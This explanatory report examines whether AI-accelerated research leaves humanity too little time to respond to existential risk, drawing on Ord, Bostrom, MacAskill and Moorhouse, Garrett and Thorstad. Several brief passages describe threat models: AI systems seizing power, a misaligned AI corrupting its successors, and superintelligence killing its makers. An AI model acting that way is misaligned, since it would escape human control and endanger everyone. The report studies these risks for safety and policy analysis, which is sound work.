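# Does accelerating AI leave too little time for humanity to respond to existential risk?

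## What does the argument about shrinking time say?

Some researchers fear that artificial intelligence will leave humanity less time to deal with dangerous technologies, including AI itself. AI that can do scientific research may bring new inventions, and the dangers that come with them, much sooner than human scientists would have. But laws, treaties and public deliberation take years, and AI may do little to speed them up. Society may therefore respond too late to dangers it would otherwise have dealt with in time.

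In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that once AI begins to speed up its own development, "the window for action may close". Their paper is the latest full statement of the argument. Its more than twenty authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems. Writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s and have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

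An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that could never fall would count, even if it killed nobody. Global catastrophic risk is a broader category that includes any risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. The Black Death may have killed a tenth of the people then alive, and the survivors rebuilt, so a plague of that size today would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one.

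Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given date, so last year's frontier system may be ordinary now. Compute is the computing capacity (chips, data centres, electricity) that developers use to train and run AI systems. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving the research that produces their successors. Chan and colleagues use the term to mean that years of advances happen in months or less.

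This report uses two terms to describe whether a response comes in time. The response window is the time between the first usable warning of a danger and the point after which nobody can prevent or reverse the harm. The response time is how long a group of people or states needs to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out.

### The premises

Put in steps, the argument runs as follows.

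1. New technology brings dangers that need a collective answer.
2. AI that automates research makes those dangers arrive faster.
3. Parts of the collective answer do not speed up to match.
4. Some failures are permanent.
5. So the chance of a failed response, including a permanent failure, rises.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) support the first premise with a long list of dangers they expect, including new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that run on AI, AI systems that seize power for themselves, and a scramble for resources in space. They argue that these dangers need a collective response because countries compete. When a technology is both dangerous and good for growth, the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety pull ahead, and the careful ones come under pressure to lower their standards. One country's restraint then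 protects nobody, and may only give the lead to a less careful one.

The second premise combines two claims, and a reader could accept the first but doubt the second. The first is that AI will accelerate AI research. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. The second is that the resulting systems will accelerate everything else, from weapons to medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept both claims. They think AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, because the total research labour of AI systems is growing several hundred times faster than that of humans.

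The third premise matters most, because the argument fails if responses speed up as much as dangers do. Chan and colleagues defend it by comparing viruses with vaccines. AI could help to design either one, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and administer it to one person at a time, and AI helps much less with those steps. They do not think this holds in every field. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital, so the two might keep pace with each other. The order in which capabilities arrive also matters, since AI models able to help with biological weapons could appear before adequate safeguards against their misuse.

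The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same comparison for the AI companies themselves. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he argues that self-improving AI would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. The slower processes, in his view, include technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand what is going on and respond.

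The fourth premise distinguishes existential risk from ordinary problems. People usually learn to manage a technology by making mistakes, seeing the damage and changing what they do. Ord points out that rapid self-improvement would make the jump from one AI model to the next larger, which would remove the chance to learn from the harm caused by moderately powerful systems. He adds that a single AI system with bad aims could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it.

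MacAskill and Moorhouse describe political routes to the same end. Dictatorships have always depended on soldiers and officials whose loyalty might waver. If AI systems replaced them, a regime could, in principle, store its supporters' values and copy them unchanged for as long as the machines ran. Treaties could also become harder to escape if two states put their automated forces under terms that neither could revoke, even after both had come to regret them. This is conjecture about technology that nobody has built, but it shows how an outcome could be permanent without extinction, and why responding late might be no better than not responding at all.

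### When is a response too late?

According to the argument, humanity can prevent irreversible harm only if its response time does not exceed the response window. In a hypothetical case, the first clear warning about a new technology comes ten years before its harm becomes irreversible, and governments need six years to notice, agree and act. They succeed with four years to spare. If technology develops ten times faster while governments respond as quickly and competently as before, the window shrinks to one year and they act five years too late.

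In symbols, let *W* be the original window and *R* the original response time. If technology moves *s* times faster and the response *k* times faster, the response succeeds when

*R*/*k* ≤ *W*/*s*, which is the same as *s*/*k* ≤ *W*/*R*.

The left side of the second form measures how much more technology has sped up than the response has, and the right side measures the initial slack, which is 10/6, or about 1.7, in the invented case. If technology speeds up tenfold, the response must become at least six times faster, so even cutting the time governments take to a quarter would not be enough. Doubling the speed of technology would also cause failure if the response still took six years, because the window would shrink to five. How worried one should be therefore depends on the slack as much as on the speed of AI, and the slack differs from one danger to the next.

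Real windows and response times are uncertain, so the conclusion is about the chance of failure. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a response could take anywhere from two to twelve years, with every length equally likely. The chance that it comes too late is 20% with a ten-year window, 70% with a five-year window, and 100% with a one-year window. A shorter window can therefore make failure more likely without making it certain.

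Dangers may also overlap. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect hard-to-reverse decisions to come "in rapid succession", and the same invented numbers can illustrate the possible effect. If one danger appears every ten years and each takes six years to deal with, governments face one at a time, with four years free before the next. If one appears every year, they have to deal with six at once, with the same diplomats, experts and parliamentary time. Each response could then take longer than six years, because that figure assumed a government with no other work.

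The test assumes that the window shrinks in step with technology, which will sometimes be false. Once a pathogen is loose, for example, how fast it spreads depends on the pathogen and on how people behave, and quicker research elsewhere does not speed it up. The window also starts at the warning, so work done beforehand does not use up response time. This is the reasoning behind much of what Chan and colleagues recommend. They want emergency plans prepared in advance, because policymaking at its normal pace could not keep up with an intelligence explosion. They also want companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated, which would bring the first usable warning forward and so lengthen the window.

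### A century in ten years

The best-known attempt to convey such a speed-up is a thought experiment by MacAskill and Moorhouse. They ask the reader to imagine that everything people discovered, built and came to believe between 1925 and 2025 had instead happened in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty newly independent states with written constitutions form within a year.

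In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union spent thirteen days close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In the compressed century, the Cuban missile crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose a response to Khrushchev's ultimatum. The captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly believes that war has started, and Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on board, has less than an hour to talk him out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Near misses like these happen more than once a year on average.

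MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations. He wrote that if he and the others had had to decide within twenty-four hours, the course they took would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's judgement after the event, and nobody can rerun the crisis to check it. It is still useful evidence, because he was considering how the same people would have handled the same facts with less time to think.

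The 31 hours are not a forecast. Ships and messengers set much of the pace in 1962, and faster research would not by itself have made a freighter cross the Atlantic in a tenth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if every process in history had accelerated equally, the same events would have happened in the same order and with the same outcome, only sooner. So the compressed century conveys the pace of change, but the danger has to come from something other than a uniform speedup.

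The argument rests on "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up but human thinking, learning and negotiating do not. This has the same effect as slowing people down while technology keeps its pace. The second thought experiment captures this better than the first. In it, the technological change of 1925 to 2025 still takes a hundred years, but everybody is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, a tenth of the normal waking time. Physicists still produce results on schedule, but the people who must decide what to do about them have a tenth of the hours in which to read, argue, reflect and change their minds. Similarly, if technology moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would still take about thirteen days, but technology would advance in that time by more than four months' worth at the normal pace.

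Institutions have fixed schedules as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the American authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic. Almost a month passed between the announcement of the trial results and the key meeting on emergency use. They suggest that one possible reason is a rule requiring the Food and Drug Administration to give at least 15 calendar days' public notice of such a meeting. If technology moved ten times faster, as much progress would happen in those 15 days as now happens in 150. This example is weaker than the one about waking hours, because a legislature that is alarmed enough can shorten a notice period very quickly, but it cannot shorten the time a person needs to understand something new. Evidence is needed to tell how much of the delay in a response is of each kind.

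MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect technology itself to speed up unevenly. They expect the largest gains in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. This is not reassuring, because drugs are among the things people would want quickly in a biological emergency.

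They argue that fast progress brings difficulties of its own, mostly because human decisions would struggle to keep up, and that people should therefore start to prepare now. They say explicitly that they are not arguing that such rapid progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate, and they expect enormous benefits from it, including longer lives and material abundance. Readers who cite the 31-hour crisis as a case for slowing AI down are adding their own conclusion to the argument.

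### Good and Vinge

The idea of a runaway in machine intelligence goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a machine that is good enough can start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" will then follow. He thought that whether it ended in utopia or in the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, in his view, was to give them the aim of serving human beings, and he did not discuss a role for governments.

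Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the loop of machines designing better machines follows from the definition. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good, who founded the idea, thus believed that speed would protect humanity, whereas the argument about shrinking time treats speed as a danger. He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

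The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the shortage of time into the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that when intelligence greater than human drives progress, progress will be much more rapid and will probably include the creation of still more intelligent beings "on a still-shorter time scale". Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Vinge thought people would be to the new machines roughly what animals are to people. To humans, the change might look like a runaway beyond any hope of control. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a range that has not yet ended, and that he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

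Vinge did not think that a longer warning would help much. He argued that even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, work would continue, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban in one place only ensures that someone else gets there first. In terms of the test, he thought the response time was close to infinite, so no window would be long enough. He thought people could only set the initial conditions.

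### Which premise do critics reject?

Critics of the argument dispute different parts of it, so a reply to one critic often doesn't address another's objection.

The premise about faster arrival is the most disputed. Some critics doubt that AI research can keep speeding itself up for long, because good ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute, and some tasks are hard to automate. Chan and colleagues discuss all of these objections and call the evidence mixed. Ord partly shares the critics' doubts, although he takes the dangers seriously. He shows that the most extreme growth, in which capability approaches infinity at a finite date, is impossible unless the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. Other critics accept that AI may soon become brilliant but deny that the world will change as fast, since someone still has to run the experiments,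 build the supply chains and satisfy the regulators. They therefore think humanity will still have a long time to respond.

Those who reject the third premise expect AI to help people respond to the danger as much as it helps create it. AI might speed up safety research, draft treaties and advise ministers. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that such advice could help significantly, but maintain that the speed of human thinking and institutional schedules would still limit how quickly people can make good decisions. The two sides disagree about *k* in the formula above, and someone who expects it to rise along with *s* has no reason to fear acceleration in itself.

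The first premise also has critics, though they rarely reject the whole argument. If a technology favours the defender, each firm or state can protect itself without a treaty. Chan and colleagues accept that progress in such fields could make the world more stable. A critic of the fourth premise thinks that humanity recovers from its mistakes, as it always has so far. That record is accurate, but anyone alive to examine it would find that humanity had always recovered, whether the risk had been small or large. If this critic is right, a late response may still kill millions of people, but the danger is a global catastrophic risk rather than an existential one.

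Someone could also accept all four premises and still welcome acceleration. The conclusion is only about the chance that a response to a given danger fails. A faster world could also bring benefits, such as an earlier cure for a pandemic or fewer years of exposure to nuclear war, and someone who gives those benefits enough weight can side with Good and hope that the machines come early.

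## Why think humanity is in a technological bottleneck?

Many people who worry that accelerating AI leaves less time to respond to existential risk also think humanity is in a technological bottleneck, a limited period in which a civilisation can destroy itself but cannot yet reliably prevent this. They believe that the danger is unusually high now and that it will fall to a low level if people survive long enough. The argument about shrinking time depends only on the first of these claims, because an engineered plague that met a late response would kill just as many people whether or not a safer age lay ahead.

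### Power and restraint

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had contributed to the American nuclear weapons programme, made an early case that humanity was in a technological bottleneck. *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955) argued that the world had become "undersized and underorganized" for its technology. During the industrial revolution, people had mostly used faster machines to do larger things in the same time, because human habits and reaction times set the length of most processes. A railway, for instance, let a government run a larger territory. While industry and states had room to spread, their growth absorbed the tensions that new technology caused. Von Neumann called this room a safety factor and thought it was running out because the effects of technology had nearly reached the size of the Earth.

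Weapons were von Neumann's clearest case. He feared that even a minor nuclear invention could decide a war before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure. Even without AI, there would then be less time to respond than a response required. He expected the crisis to develop far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, though he thought it presumptuous to say whether war would come. The only safeguard he could see was a long sequence of small, correct decisions, but these take time, and he blamed the crisis on the speed of progress.

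In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) told a similar story about planets in general, in which intelligent creatures discover the laws of nature and soon acquire the power to transform their world. Some of these civilisations place limits on what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Sagan thought the human version would take a few centuries, so a visitor who landed on Earth at a random moment would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of arriving during it. (One ten-millionth of the planet's 4.5 billion years is 450 years.) The calculation assumes that the period lasts only a few centuries, so it is no evidence that the danger will end.

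Sagan also spoke of humanity's technological adolescence, a phrase that implies people will grow out of it. He saw some signs that they were. In a commentary for the tenth anniversary of his television series *Cosmos*, since posted online as *Our Technological Adolescence*, he marvelled that walls between hostile ideologies had come down, something that had once seemed impossible.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) dates the period from July 1945, when American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb, and expects it to last no more than a few centuries. Humanity's power has grown quickly since then and its wisdom "only falteringly, if at all", so the risk keeps rising. He thinks this cannot last, because either people will act decisively to protect themselves or the risk will eventually destroy their future. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he believed this was the most dangerous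 period humanity would ever encounter.

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at one in ten thousand over the next century. If he is even roughly right, people are now a far greater threat to humanity than nature is. But while geologists can estimate natural risks from the record of past impacts and eruptions, nobody has a similar record for engineered pandemics or advanced AI, so the one-in-six estimate is mostly Ord's judgement. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a similar estimate, a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, but people who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most.

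The history of near misses is firmer evidence, though it doesn't give us a probability. On Arkhipov's submarine in the Cuban missile crisis, the captain and the political officer both supported a launch. Ord writes that their agreement would have been enough on any of the other three submarines sent to Cuba. This one also needed Arkhipov's consent, but only because he commanded the flotilla and happened to be on board. The episode shows that preventing a launch could depend on which submarine one officer had boarded. Nobody knows what would have followed a launch, and a nuclear war might not have permanently ended humanity's prospects.

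### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) offers a more general reason to expect restraint to fail. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where nobody can put a ball back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. This is hard to establish, since an urn with no black balls would have produced the same history.

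Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he did not know how hard it would be to build a bomb. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics would have led clever people to guess at the reason. Sooner or later someone would have destroyed a city, and others would have copied them.

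Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means a global catastrophe at least as bad as 15% of the world's people dying, or global economic output falling by more than half for over a decade.

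The semi-anarchic default condition roughly describes the world today. States cannot watch everyone closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this and that no punishment would deter them. That is more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people.

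He describes four types of vulnerability:

- **Easy nukes (Type 1).** Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can bring it about.
- **Safe first strike (Type 2a).** Powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do it. If each side in the Cold War had been able to track the other's missile submarines, whoever struck first might have escaped retaliation, and neither side would have dared to wait.
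- **Worse global warming (Type 2b).** A great many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating.
- **Surprising strangelets (Type 0).** A technology has a hidden danger, and people go ahead because they have misjudged it, as when a physics experiment unexpectedly starts to convert the planet into an exotic form of matter.

Scientists have made serious misjudgements with nuclear weapons. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo test of 1954 would produce an explosion of 6 megatons. It produced 15, because one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb contributed to the explosion when they had assumed it would not. During the Second World War, other scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than in the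 earlier one.

Bostrom then imagines that the wartime scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted the whole world to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead. If so, competition would have kept them from taking the ten years, even though they had a warning and knew what they ought to do.

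Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing the range of human motives, policing far more effectively, and building much stronger global governance. He expects only limited help from the first two. Halving the number of would-be destroyers, for example, might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because the most destructive technologies would need only a handful of users. To show what thorough policing might involve, he describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of such measures because he considers them well known. But they matter here, because the same equipment could help a tyranny last forever.

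In the simplest version of the urn metaphor, people have no time to respond, because the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. Bostrom recognises that real inventions often come with some warning, which he compares to balls whose texture hints at their colour. The warning would help most if people used it to develop a protective technology first. If no protective technology is possible, however, the world stays vulnerable for as long as the dangerous knowledge survives. The hypothesis therefore gives reason to worry about the present, but not to expect that the danger will pass. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

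### Has AI silenced the galaxy?

If other civilisations have been through the same period, humanity might learn from what happened to them. Astronomers have looked for signs of alien technology for about sixty years and found none. One possible explanation is a Great Filter, a barrier that stops intelligent life from becoming widespread. The filter might come early, if life rarely begins, or late, if technological civilisations soon die out.

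In *Is Artificial Intelligence the Great Filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) suggests that the filter could be AI. He assumes that other civilisations arise in the Milky Way and develop AI early in their technical history. Rival groups turn it into a weapon, and its fast decisions could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. Civilisations that survive this go on to build superintelligence, which may regard its makers as a nuisance and kill them, perhaps with an engineered virus. A species spread over several planets might survive the loss of one, but AI can advance faster than space travel because it depends largely on computation, while space travel is limited by energy, materials and a hostile environment. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another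 planet may take many decades or even centuries. If the same is true everywhere, a typical civilisation would last only 100 to 200 years after it starts to use radio.

He then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending out radio signals at any one time:

*N* = *R* · *f*ₚ · *n*ₑ · *f*ₗ · *f*ᵢ · *f*ₜ · *L*

*R* is the number of stars that form each year, *f*ₚ is the fraction of stars with planets, and *n*ₑ is the average number of planets suited to life in each planetary system. *f*ₗ is the fraction of those planets on which life develops, *f*ᵢ is the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, and *f*ₜ is the fraction of intelligent species that develop advanced technology. *L* is the number of years for which a civilisation uses radio.

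Garrett takes the product of the first three terms to be about 0.1 and, on optimistic assumptions, the product of the next three to be 0.1 as well. A new radio civilisation then appears in the galaxy about once a century, and *N* is about 0.01 × *L*. If civilisations last 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at a time, which would explain why nobody has heard from them. If they lasted a million years, there would be about 10,000.

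The silence is consistent with civilisations being short-lived, but also with other explanations. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values for the middle terms many orders of magnitude below 0.1. If those terms multiply to one in a million, the galaxy would contain on average only a tenth of a civilisation at a time, even if each lasted a million years. We would then expect silence for reasons unrelated to AI. Garrett adds that current instruments cover so little of the sky at once that they would probably miss a handful of civilisations.

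Garrett infers the estimate of 100 to 200 years from how quickly AI and space travel seem to be progressing on Earth, not from astronomical data. Ours is the only known civilisation and it still exists, so nobody has observed a complete lifetime. Counting from the first use of radio in the 1890s, a 200-year lifetime would end in the 2090s, but that date is only as reliable as the guess about AI and space travel.

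Another difficulty is that a superintelligence would still exist after killing its makers, and Garrett himself says that machines would be especially well suited to spreading across the galaxy. He takes the absence of any sign of such machines as further evidence that something stops technological civilisations within a few centuries. But this requires the machines to die as well, or never to get started. A nuclear war could destroy both the machines and their makers, but the engineered virus would leave the machines in place. One could reply that such machines stay at home or are hard to see, but then astronomers could infer little about whether AI kills its makers from seeing no machines.

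These objections weaken Garrett's estimate more than his advice. He wants strict international regulation of AI to be established quickly, although he fears that rules will always lag behind the technology. The case for such rules depends on what AI can do on Earth, and our failure to detect alien civilizations adds little to it.

### Will the danger ever pass?

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) questions the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives. He asks why anyone should expect the drop. Those who think risk is high now blame powerful technology, and later technology will be more powerful still, so their reasoning seems to imply that risk will rise.

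The view that reducing existential risk is worth more than almost anything else depends heavily on whether humanity is in a bottleneck. In Thorstad's simplest model, humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, and each century it survives has the same value. The expected number of future centuries is (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is only four if the risk is 20%. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth a tenth of one century's value, because humanity would still face the same risk in every later century.

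A time of perils changes the result if the period is short. The table shows Thorstad's figures for the same reduction when risk is 20% a century during the period and lower afterwards. It also shows the chance of surviving the period.

| Length of dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Value if later risk is 1% a century | Value if later risk is 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 centuries | 16 centuries |
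| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 centuries | 2.8 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

So the stakes are as huge as Ord describes only if the danger ends soon and leaves very little risk behind. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect this and finds them all inconclusive.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad complains that neither explains in much detail why this should happen or how it would reduce risk by enough. Greater unity, for instance, would make each government care about the whole world instead of just its own citizens. But several countries already hold at least 5% of the world's people, so for them the importance of preventing extinction would rise at most twentyfold, and he thinks risk would have to fall by much more than that. This calculation probably understates what unity could do. In Bostrom's first-strike case, the danger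 comes from two states that fear each other, and a lasting union between them would remove the reason to strike, regardless of how much either cared about the rest of the world.

A second hope comes from an economic model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020, in which risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that most people who think risk is high blame technology rather than consumption, and that research meant for safety can create new dangers. For example, a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, while in practice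 each country would prefer to leave the expense to others. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a commenter suspects that the model's optimistic result depends mainly on an assumption that safety research reduces risk at a fast exponential rate, though the commenter had not checked this.

The third hope is that people will settle other planets. Thorstad agrees that this would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but those make up a tiny part of Ord's estimate. He doubts that a superintelligent machine able to take over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". This counts against Garrett too, because if nearby colonies offer little protection, a civilisation gains little by settling them before it builds superintelligence. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, since even light would take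 years to travel between them, but Thorstad thinks they are many millennia away. Rendall, who criticises Thorstad's view of space settlement in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), still suspects that humanity needs "a real game-changer" to survive in the long run.

AI might end the danger. Bostrom has suggested that a single AI-assisted authority could manage every other existential risk, and Good hoped in 1966 that an ultraintelligent machine would save humanity. Thorstad, who elsewhere doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, sets this possibility aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. That leaves a large gap in his case, since many of those who expect the danger to end soon expect AI to end it. But relying on AI is hardly comforting, because people would have to give great power to a machine or to whoever controls it, and they might get only one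 chance to do it well.

High risk also cannot go on indefinitely. If it stayed at 20% a century, humanity would have about a one in ten chance of lasting another thousand years, so if anyone is alive in the distant future, risk has almost certainly fallen by then. But this gives no reason to expect that humanity will survive that long.

Thorstad's objections don't challenge the estimates of present danger, because he accepts a 20% risk for the sake of argument. They matter more to people who want to hurry through the dangerous period, since hurrying helps only if the period that follows is safer.

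## Can AI speed up AI research, and has it begun to?

AI can make dangerous technologies arrive in quicker succession only if it does much of the research behind them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it soon will, and that this would greatly speed up technological progress even if AI never improved itself. Others expect a more dramatic speedup, because AI would also accelerate AI research and each gain would make the next come sooner. In November 2026, a group that had looked for signs of this inside Anthropic reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of its own AI.

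### More research labour without more scientists

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. If human effort grew by 4% a year, 500 times that rate would be 2,000%, which would multiply AI labour by 21 each year.

Several trends multiply together to produce this growth. Since 2010, developers have increased the computation used in notable frontier training runs about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms have meanwhile cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year. Developers also improve models after the main training, for instance by teaching them to use tools or reason for longer, and Anthropic has informally estimated that this adds another factor of three. Together, these gains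 are equivalent to increasing the computation behind the best models more than thirtyfold a year. Companies also keep adding chips to run the finished models. These figures are rough. The 90% confidence interval for the growth in training computation between 2022 and 2024 runs from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

Growth this fast can go unnoticed at first. Suppose AI contributes 1% as much research labour as humans do. If that labour multiplies by 21 every year, it reaches 21% of the human total after one year, more than four times the human total after two, and about 90 times after three. This growth doesn't require AI to improve itself. The trends arose while people did nearly all AI research, and they only have to continue for some years after AI can stand in for a human researcher.

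An equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 helps to explain why this could be enough for a century of progress in a decade. Let *A* be the level of technology and *L* the amount of research labour. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *L*ᵃ · *A*¹⁻ᵇ

The left side is the speed of progress, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* is at most 1 and is lower when people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The number *b* is positive and represents good ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances.

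Dividing both sides by *A* gives technology's growth rate, *k* · *L*ᵃ/*A*ᵇ. This rate stays steady only if technology grows *a*/*b* times as fast as research labour. So if research labour grows ten times faster than it used to, technology will eventually grow ten times faster too, whatever the values of *a* and *b*. That would require research effort to grow by roughly 50% a year instead of 5%, which AI labour could achieve even if it grew much more slowly than it has recently. But the model assumes that only labour is scarce, and much research also needs laboratories, factories and trials.

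### When AI improves AI

The same equation can describe a feedback loop, as Ord explains in his paper on intelligence explosions. Let *A* now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour AI can do with a given amount of compute, *C*. The total AI labour is then *C* · *A*. Putting this in place of *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *C*ᵃ · *A*ʳ, where *r* = 1 + *a* − *b*

If compute stays constant, *r* determines whether the loop speeds up. Better software supplies more labour, which produces still better software, but the next improvement is harder to find. When *a* is larger than *b*, *r* is above 1 and the extra labour more than makes up for the extra difficulty. When *b* is larger, progress continues, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. The table gives the length of successive doublings if the first takes 12 months.

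| Value of *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In the bottom row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 41 months. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line, or asymptote, at 41 months. Ord is not sure anyone in the field expects this to happen. People in the field think some limit would stop the growth first, though perhaps only after capability had risen enormously.

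Small differences in *r* matter a lot over time. If *r* is 0.9, the tenth doubling takes 22 months, and if *r* is 1.1, it takes just over six. Nobody has measured *r* precisely enough to rule out either value. The equation describes only efficiency, so it accounts for more AI researchers but not cleverer ones. Ord therefore regards the equation as something of a lower bound.

### How long does each cycle take?

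In these equations, AI improves continuously, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can do any research. Ord calls the time for one full cycle the "generation time" and argues that other modellers have neglected it.

If every generation takes six months, only ten fit into five years, and capability is still finite at the end, even if each system is a thousand times better than the one before. A vertical asymptote requires the time per generation to shrink rapidly towards zero. If the first generation takes six months, the second three months, the third six weeks, and so on, infinitely many fit into one year. Capability would then approach infinity even if every generation added the same fixed amount.

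Ord concludes that growth towards an asymptote is harder to achieve than recent models imply. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. For example, if capability *A* improves at a rate proportional to *A* · log(*A*), it rises as an exponential of an exponential but remains finite at every date. He expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth to end once developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

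Ord's result rules out infinite capability under a fixed cycle, but the time to respond could still be very short. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so new systems can already follow one another within a month or two. How much each model helped to build the next is not public. If each generation took two months and doubled the efficiency of AI software, efficiency would rise 64-fold in a year, even if the cycle never got shorter. If a parliament needed two years to pass a law, AI software would be about 4,000 times as efficient at the end of that period as at the start.

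### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad thinks the loop would probably stall much earlier. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that runaway growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim and that its proponents have not supplied enough evidence for it.

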